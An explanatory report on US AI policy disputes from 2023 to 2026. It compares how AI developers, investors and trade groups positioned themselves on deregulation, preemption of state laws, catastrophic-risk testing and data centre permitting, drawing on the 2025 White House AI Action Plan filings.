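# Industry Positions on Deregulation and Catastrophic-Risk Testing in AI Policy

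## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Since 2023, American lawmakers, officials and technology companies have argued over how many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) the federal government should remove or stop the states from making. They have also argued over whether it should require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. Industry participants include AI developers, the firms that sell them chips and computing power, their investors, and the associations that lobby for all of these. A company's position on deregulation does not determine its position on testing.

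A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most American bills define the term more precisely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26. A company that trains such models is a *frontier developer*, and many bills reserve their heavier duties for developers above a certain revenue. *Catastrophic risk* typically means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found similar harm thresholds in every current US bill. The European Union also counts violations of rights and environmental harm.

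*Catastrophic-risk testing* checks whether a model could contribute to such harm and whether its safeguards would prevent it. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with the government's testing office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 questions, whose answers could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. On safeguards, the models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. A question set like this measures knowledge but cannot show whether a novice could make anything with it.

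### Three things called deregulation

"Deregulation" covers at least three policies. The most contested is overriding or repealing laws written specifically for AI. President Trump did this in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Efforts to override state AI laws are another example. Because nearly all rules on catastrophic risk are specific to AI, this is the kind of deregulation that can conflict with testing.

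Loosening existing federal rules is a separate issue from catastrophic-risk testing. Companies that sell AI for medicine or lending must follow rules that regulators wrote long before the products existed. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI developers apply to have such rules modified or waived, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). A waiver for a diagnostic tool has little bearing on whether its underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

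Disputes over permits for data centres, and for the power plants and lines that supply them, are about land, water and electricity bills. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The administration treats permitting separately from the fight over state AI laws. Its December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but exempts state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

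A company can want all of this and still want its models tested. A faster permit for a substation does not remove any safety check on the model that uses the electricity, and a developer that dislikes five state testing laws may be content with one federal law. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes close to combining the two positions. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. At the same meeting, the executives agreed to help pay for local schools or cut energy costs to soften opposition to the data centres on which their firms are spending hundreds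 of billions of dollars.

The accord is weak evidence that its signatories want oversight. It is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes, and some signatories already did part of what it asks. It does not show whether any of them would accept mandatory testing.

### From voluntary testing to a power to block

"Oversight" is as vague a term as "deregulation". The table ranks the main forms of oversight from weakest to strongest, by how much control over the decision the developer loses.

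| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary testing | The developer chooses to let outsiders test a model, and can stop | Executive order of June 2026 |
| 2. Published safety framework | The developer publishes how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to release a model | California's SB 53 |
| 3. Incident reporting | The developer must tell the government of serious safety failures by a deadline | New York's RAISE Act |
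| 4. Compliance audit | An outsider checks that the developer follows its own framework | Illinois's SB 315 |
| 5. Independent assessment | An outsider judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate | Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
| 6. Mandatory pre-deployment evaluation | The law requires a test before public release | Draft executive order that the White House dropped in May 2026 |
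| 7. Power to block | An authority can stop or reverse a release | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill |

The June 2026 order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process to identify models with advanced hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access to them. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, so a developer can decline. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models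 meet it, with no outside check.

Incident reporting happens after something has gone wrong, and the bills differ mainly in how soon they require a report. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. These figures come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with the draft Great American AI Act.

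Companies that support "third-party audits" often don't make clear whether they mean a compliance audit or an independent assessment. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether a model can help make nerve agents, but sets the threshold for concern far too high. A compliance auditor will pass the developer for running the test and applying the threshold, whereas an independent assessor can object to the threshold itself. The draft Great American AI Act would have required a federally licensed organisation to verify compliance every six months and also judge whether the developer's measures were adequate to the risk.

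A mandatory test is also different from a power to block a release. A law could require a developer to run an evaluation and file the result, but leave it free to release the model whatever the result. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain, and that power would not depend on a compulsory test before each release. A system like drug approval combines mandatory testing with the power to block. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a plan then under discussion to review by the Food and Drug Administration, the National Law Review reported.

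The ranking is by degree of control, and a measure that ranks low can involve more thorough testing than one that ranks higher. The best example is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No published safety framework gives outsiders as much access. But CAISI cannot require a company to submit a model or to withhold one from release.

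The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the filings and bills in this dispute use "CAISI". Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to evaluate risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A company that asks for federal testing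 by CAISI is therefore asking for testing by a very small office, unless it also asks for the office to get more money and authority. OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more money.

### How preemption works

Under *preemption*, federal law overrides state law on the same matter, so even a strong state rule can lose its effect. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, and courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one.

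A president cannot override state laws by decree, so the December 2025 executive order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider adopting a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the existing federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. In July 2026, that commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy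 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The draft Great American AI Act would have barred, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how companies offer or use them. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that this distinction would be clear in practice. A state law on chatbots might be allowed as a rule about a product, but if it required changes to how a company trains the model, a court could treat it as a rule about development.

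*Floor preemption* overrides only weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. For example, if Congress passed a law that didn't require audits, Illinois's requirement of outside audits would survive under floor preemption but not under full preemption. In November 2026, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors proposed changing its preemption clause to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company's statement that it "supports preemption" therefore means little unless it is clear which state laws would be overridden and what federal duty, if any, would replace them.

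### The participants

The frontier developers in this dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) and Meta. Safety rules would bind them directly, but they are also the firms best able to pay for compliance, so a developer's support for a rule can come from worry about the risk, the hope of burdening smaller rivals, or both. Their leaders disagree about the danger even when they sign the same text. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on leading firms to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down fears of runaway AI, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported on the day of the accord.

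Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips. They earn more when anyone builds more AI, so they have a strong interest in permits and electricity. Duties on frontier developers affect this part of their business only indirectly. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have put obligations on computing providers as well, but CSIS found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. The categories overlap, since Google is both a developer and a cloud company, and Microsoft and Amazon train their own models. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

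The most active investors in the debate are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds companies when they are just starting. Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as an advocate for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the largest technology companies, though it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review, start-ups generally favour light regulation because they fear that compliance costs could bankrupt them before they make a profit.

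Most companies also lobby through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice represent mainly internet companies, BSA represents makers of business software, Engine represents start-ups, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet represent companies across the technology sector. Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every sort, many of which buy AI and will never train a frontier model.

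Member companies' dues or contributions pay for most of this work, and a large company often funds several groups at once. Amazon, Google and Meta, for example, have belonged to both CCIA and NetChoice. A group's name can also mislead readers about who funds it. Google has listed Engine among the outside organisations it supports, so Engine's case for start-ups is not independent of the largest firms. Even so, a group's position is not necessarily that of every member. Staff draft letters that most members can accept, a member that disagrees may keep quiet, and Chamber of Progress states that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over what it says. A letter under a company's own name is better evidence of what that company wants.

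### Timeline

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trump still resists anything that might hinder the industry, and the Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, expects new federal rules to be hard to enact.

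| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders testing and reporting by AI developers | Linklaters |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | CSIS |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Linklaters |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | CSIS |
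| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | White House |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to frontier models | White House |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 29 September 2026 | Technology executives sign the White House accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
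| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate | Lau and colleagues |

### What the evidence can reveal

Companies have left several kinds of record in these three years. A filing to government shows what a company asks for when it has almost nothing to lose by asking. Rules that it drafts itself show which duties it can accept when it chooses the wording, and its response to an actual bill shows whether it will accept duties written by others. A company's conduct under outside testing is harder to fake, because cooperation can delay a product. Political spending indicates priorities, but a donation can rarely be tied to a specific provision. Studies of cost and competition help to judge whether a stated fear or a suspected motive is plausible, though they don't directly reveal anyone's preferences.

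## What companies and associations told the White House in 2025

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain. The request closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, lists 10,068 responses. Because everyone answered the same question in the same few weeks, the filings are easier to compare than letters about different bills in different years. Anthropic (2025) filed on 6 March, TechNet (2025) on 11 March and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) on 14 March, the same day as NetChoice's *Comment for the Record* (2025).

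NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) leaned towards deregulation. It asked for ways to sustain American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". A company that wanted stricter rules had to say so in reply to a question about avoiding them. The request named data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement among its topics, as the Washington consultancy ML Strategies noted, and respondents could choose which to address. A company that did not mention liability may therefore have had no view on it, or may have preferred to write about another topic, such as electricity.

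Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's 15-page filing. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long, and Anthropic's filing is 10. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarize Andreessen Horowitz's requests in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open-source AI, published its own list of recommendations.

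The table's other entries come from three press round-ups: Axios's *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* and Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025). These summarize each filing in a few lines, so a dash means only that the summary mentions no request on that point.

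| Party | State laws | Government testing | Developer liability | Open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state rules on frontier model security for firms that join a federal programme | Voluntary | Protection for firms that join | Wants both open and closed models | Lehane |
| Anthropic | No request | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | No request | Export limits on certain model weights | Anthropic |
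| Google | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the results | None for misuse by customers | No request | Google |
| Microsoft | — | Support for NIST | — | — | Axios |
| Meta | Warns that differing state rules raise costs | — | — | No restrictions; government should use them | PYMNTS |
| Amazon | — | — | — | — | PYMNTS |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | Opposes burdensome duties on model development | Punish those who break existing laws | Support them | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
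| TechNet | Moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards exist | Base any new rules on voluntary standards | — | — | Axios |
| NetChoice | Federal privacy law that overrides state ones | — | — | — | Lima-Strong |
| USTelecom | — | — | Separate developers' liability from deployers' | — | Lima-Strong |
| AI Alliance | — | — | — | Government should give them priority | AI Alliance |

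Microsoft's and Amazon's reported requests mainly concern electricity, permits, access to data, worker training and government use of AI. The companies that wrote about state laws, testing and open models disagreed more sharply with one another.

### Overriding state laws

OpenAI proposed that companies volunteer to work with the federal government on testing and share what they learned about risks, in return for protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The Commerce Department would run the programme, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute, and serve as a single point of contact for the whole government. Participants would also get classified intelligence on threats and an easier route to government contracts. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws.

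OpenAI gave two arguments for this exchange. First, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, by the count Lehane cited, so a company operating nationally might have to follow many different sets of rules. Second, states can enforce their laws more easily against American firms than Chinese ones, so the laws would burden only the American side of the competition. The 781 figure is a poor measure of the problem OpenAI wanted to solve, because it counts AI proposals of every kind, most of which would never become law, whereas the relief would cover only rules on frontier model security. Lehane's one example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

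Google wanted Congress to override state laws that affect frontier models and replace them with a national framework focused on national security. Under its proposal, developers would be exempt from the state laws whether or not they let the government test their models. OpenAI's proposal would require them to take part in testing first.

TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios. The moratorium's length would depend on when Congress or a federal agency adopted standards, and Axios reports no deadline for doing so. If none were ever adopted, states would have given up their power to regulate frontier model development without getting national standards in return.

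IBM, Uber and JPMorgan Chase also asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Uber was concerned about rules on low-risk uses such as pricing, and JPMorgan argued that existing banking regulators and rules could handle AI in finance. Neither company trains frontier models, and their requests are not evidence of their views on catastrophic-risk testing.

Andreessen Horowitz distinguished between making a model and using it. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared AI to the computer, saying that no law tells a manufacturer how to build one, but the law punishes a person who uses it to hurt someone. They argued that the federal government should lead in regulating models because the market for them is national, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They also opposed burdensome rules on development at any level, calling the fears behind them speculative. Punishing harmful use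 works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can also compensate the victim, but badly for a biological attack, because punishment comes after the deaths and the attacker could never compensate for them. A required test before release is almost by definition a rule about development, so anyone who fully accepts the investors' distinction has to reject mandatory testing.

### Testing for national security

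OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the federal government to be able to test frontier models, but they disagreed about whether it should ever be able to make testing mandatory.

Lehane described OpenAI's programme as "purely voluntary and optional". Federal agencies would offer secure sites for testing, help set standards for evaluating and safeguarding models, and examine foreign models for back doors or malign influence. OpenAI offered its cooperation in exchange for preemption, so the filing can't show whether the company would have wanted the testing otherwise.

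Google argued that the government should evaluate models in the areas where it knows more than any company, such as nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines on security and on scaling up models responsibly, study safeguards that are hard to remove, and help private evaluators set up in business. It also proposed an international rule that it called "home government" testing and summarized as "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of repeating them.

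The proposal would spare Google from repeating the same test in many countries, and it would let governments without expert staff rely on governments that have it. But the governments relying on others would depend on a test that Google wanted to keep voluntary in the United States. Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of AI models.

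Anthropic was the only one of the three to say that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test AI systems for critical national security risks if evidence shows that the systems pose them. It wanted the government to first build the means to gather that evidence. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security evaluations with defence and intelligence agencies, provide classified computing for the tests, and hire a team with expertise in both AI and security.

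Anthropic cited its own test results as evidence that this was urgent. It had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was getting better at supporting some parts of biological weapons development, and had confirmed this in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

Anthropic showed some resolve in asking for even a conditional duty from an administration that had just revoked one. But it did not say how much evidence would meet the condition or who would judge that evidence, and it did not ask for a power to block a release.

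Some advocacy groups wanted more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for federal oversight of safety protocols for advanced AI, Lima-Strong reports, and the youth-led group Encode wanted frontier models designated as critical infrastructure so that existing duties to report cyber incidents would apply to them. But civil society groups, like industry, were divided. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked NIST to continue developing voluntary standards, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned against licensing AI.

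### Who should pay when a model causes harm

Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it. It said developers often can't see how customers use a model, so they should provide documentation but not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". *America crafts an AI action plan*, a Platformer newsletter column about the filings, applied this principle to a person who uses a future Google model to create a new pathogen. Google would not be responsible, apparently because it did not know what the person was going to do.

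Google's principle that control decides who is responsible doesn't clearly exempt the developer when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. The developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and is usually the only party that can test it before release, so under that principle it should answer for weak safeguards.

USTelecom, which represents telephone and internet companies, also wanted a clear division between developers and deployers, the firms that build AI into their own services. Many of its members are deployers, and it wanted "upfront obligations" on developers to be transparent and reduce discrimination, according to Lima-Strong. Google, a developer, thought deployers would often be best placed to understand and manage the risks of particular uses. Both wanted "clear" liability rules, but each had a reasonable argument for giving the other side more of the responsibility.

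### China and open models

Most of the developers based their arguments on competition with China, and several cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1's reasoning ability was close to that of leading American models. It is also an open model, meaning that DeepSeek published its *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it, and DeepSeek can't recall the copies.

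OpenAI saw DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that the government should protect American firms from burdensome state laws and let them train on copyrighted material, since Chinese developers would train on it anyway. Andreessen Horowitz took R1 as a warning of what happens when a country fails to put competitiveness first. According to Platformer, Meta argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and leave DeepSeek to set the world's standard.

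Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from R1, that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American. It judged that R1 itself was not dangerous enough to matter for national security, but in Anthropic's tests the model answered most questions about biological weapons, even when users made their malicious purpose plain. A later open model might have the knowledge to be dangerous and answer just as readily. Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls on chips, including Nvidia's H20, which the rules at the time did not cover.

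One event could hardly prove all these conclusions, and most of the companies had held their views before it. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for the same policies before DeepSeek was widely known. The argument from China was popular partly because it was hard to oppose. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an American debate framed as a race for supremacy, in which caution about AI can seem unpatriotic.

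The companies' positions on open models closely followed their products. Meta gave its Llama models away and wanted no restrictions. Mistral, a French start-up that also publishes weights, agreed. IBM, which offers open models too, wanted export controls to cover hardware but not weights. Anthropic, which sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" but did not say which ones. Depending on its scope, such a rule could protect secret weights from theft or stop American companies from releasing open models, since publishing weights online exports them to every country. OpenAI, then known mainly for closed models, called the choice between open and closed false and said the country needed both.

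Meta and Anthropic both argued for positions that suit their businesses, though that doesn't make either position wrong. Outside researchers and small firms can study and adapt open models, but a developer can't withdraw one after discovering that it is dangerous. According to Platformer, Meta's case left out that researchers had built applications for the Chinese military on Llama.

### The case for small firms

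Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest argument on behalf of start-ups. A large company can give a new reporting duty to its legal department, but some start-ups have no lawyer, so the same rule costs them more in proportion to their size. The firm concluded that rules on model development protect incumbents. It also wanted a national institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and tools for evaluating models.

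The argument is strongest against rules that apply to every developer and much weaker against bills that put their heavier duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, since a firm without a lawyer is unlikely to earn that much. It is also unclear which companies the investors mean by "startup". They wrote that all of the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups, which makes sense only if the word includes companies like OpenAI.

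Other filers had different ideas about how to help small firms. Mistral wanted vigorous antitrust enforcement so that start-ups could compete with the largest companies, PYMNTS reports. NetChoice, whose members have included several of those companies, asked the administration to settle its antitrust cases against major AI investors, including the one over Google's search engine. TechNet suggested tax credits or grants for companies that adopt AI responsibly. The filers all favoured competition, but they disagreed about whether regulators or the largest companies were the main threat to it.

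### Counting the word "safety"

Platformer counted uses of the word "safety" in the main developers' filings and found one each in OpenAI's and Google's and none in Meta's. Anthropic's used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. The author concluded that the companies had heeded Vice President J.D. Vance's warning against "hand-wringing about safety" in a February speech in Paris. He disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

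The count for OpenAI is too low. The word appears three times in its filing, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a single item about foreign regulators and standards bodies. The correction hardly affects the author's point, because none of the three uses refers to the dangers of OpenAI's models.

A larger problem is that the companies and associations chose their words for the new administration. They knew that it associated "safety" with the Biden order it had revoked, and which words it liked. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order, Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle", and the Chamber of Commerce began by agreeing with the order. A company that wanted testing had good reason to call it something else. Anthropic presented biological weapons as a matter of national security, a tactic that Platformer's author likened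 to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

The word count is therefore a poor way to rank the filings. It puts Google level with OpenAI and barely ahead of Meta, though Google asked for government evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The same firms could also speak more freely through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Response* (2025), sent to the same office on 14 March, describes the group's work as developing best practices for managing the most significant risks to national security and the public. One can't infer from the missing word that Meta ignores the risks, or from its membership of the forum that it wants mandatory tests.

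The count does capture how companies adapt to those in power. Comparing these filings with what the same companies wrote to the Biden administration on the same subject would provide better evidence. If only the vocabulary changed, that would suggest the companies were being diplomatic, but a change in their requests would suggest that they had made the earlier ones for tactical reasons.

### The evidence that commenters supply

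A systematic study can avoid some of these problems by looking at what commenters cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies dominate the information that reaches regulators. The theory of information capture is that firms gain control over rules by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check.

The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 requests and proposed rules about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664 comments. They then used one language model to extract the citations and another to help sort the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. In a check against hand-marked comments,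 about four in five of the citations the first model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations in those comments. Of 623 high-confidence classifications that the researchers checked, 620 were right.

After adjusting for comment length, the researchers found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations made more than half of these self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

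That is a useful check on a common suspicion, but the study measures citations, and a company's most valuable information may not come with one. For example, Anthropic reported in its filing that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. It based this on its own tests and gave no source that a reader could look up. A regulator might find that one sentence more persuasive than a page of footnotes, but it would add little or nothing to a citation count. The study also doesn't cover private meetings, where a company can present results that it would not put in a public filing.

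The researchers excluded 10,452 comments for being too short, and individuals wrote 8,327 of them. The results therefore describe organisations that can write long submissions and don't show what the public thinks.

### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It was also to look for back doors and malign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The plan did not require any developer to submit a model.

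In its plan, the White House told agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. This was well short of the preemption that OpenAI and Google had asked for. Preemption needed an act of Congress, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. NetChoice (2025), which supports preemption, still praised the plan in an October filing for recognising the danger of a "50-state patchwork of AI laws", though the plan's wording doesn't support so strong a reading.

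Several other parts of the plan resemble requests in the filings. VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* describes the White House's support for open-source and open-weight AI. Meta, Mistral, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for open models. The White House also told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not rest on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reported that Microsoft stood to gain from this, but neither Axios nor PYMNTS lists such a request among those Microsoft made.

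Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its filing. It welcomed the attention to safety testing while asking for stricter export controls and transparency standards. "Reflect" could mean that officials adopted Anthropic's ideas or just that the two documents agree. Many filers had asked for faster permits and more government use of AI, so no single filer can take credit for those parts.

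A match between a request and a policy is weak evidence of influence, because both can have the same cause. The administration had revoked Biden's order and announced its aims before it asked for comments, and companies then wrote filings to suit those aims. When the plan repeated a company's language about burdensome rules, that language may have come from the White House originally. As Tran and colleagues note, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes a similar point about regulation in general: a rule that agrees with one group's wishes does not by itself show that the group controlled the regulator.

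Research on whether comments influence ordinary rulemaking is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others that found agencies respond to comments and businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The influence of comments on the Action Plan is even harder to trace. An agency making a binding rule must consider the comments it receives and usually explains its response. The White House had no such duty for a policy plan, so there is no official account of which comments changed it.

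The decision on testing is the one most likely to reflect industry influence, because it went against the administration's earlier tone. Vance had mocked worries about safety in February, and in March Platformer described the AI Safety Institute as "currently being gutted". By July the White House was giving the renamed institute new work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all asked for federal testing, which may have helped save the institute. Security officials may also have wanted the tests for their own reasons. The plan left out the one testing request that only Anthropic, of the three, had made: a legal duty to test if the evidence showed critical risks.

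## Requests for faster data centre and power permits

The developers that disagreed about testing in 2025 all wanted more electricity and faster permits for data centres, power plants and power lines. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses "permitting" differently, to mean requiring developers to get a permit for an AI model, which the order rules out.

### Which approvals a data centre needs

A large data centre needs separate approvals for the building, the power plants that supply it and the lines that carry the electricity. The times in the table come from Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025), which argues for shortening them.

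| Approval | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | Mostly local and state governments | Often several years |
| Environmental review | Federal agencies, and some states under their own laws | Can take years at federal level |
| Transmission lines | Mainly state utility commissions | New projects have averaged over 10 years to complete since 2005 |
| Grid connection | The utility or regional grid operator | Typically 4 to 6 years for a power plant |

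The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. It applies only when a federal agency is involved in the project, for example by leasing land for it. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers* lists other permits a project may need, such as permits to fill wetlands, discharge cooling water or run large generators, along with local permits for noise, traffic and grading.

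A developer generally needs every approval except the grid connection before starting construction. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 would need its approvals by 2026. Chinese regulators typically issue construction permits in three to six months, though Anthropic did not recommend copying their system.

A data centre on private land may need little federal review, although such review gets much of the attention in Washington. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a legal commentary, puts community support first among the factors that decide whether a data centre gets built, followed by state and local zoning.

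Applicants cause some of the delay themselves by requesting power for projects they are unlikely to build. In August 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of them, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026). When the utility Exelon adopted rules to filter out unserious projects, its expected data centre load fell by 40%. Texas now considers applications in batches and asks for a deposit, a signed customer and proof of land and equipment orders.

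Critics of permitting reform also dispute that strict rules are the problem. *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, an opinion article in The Nation, argues that understaffing and poor communication cause most permitting delays. If so, agencies need more staff, and shorter deadlines could make their reviews worse.

### What the companies asked for

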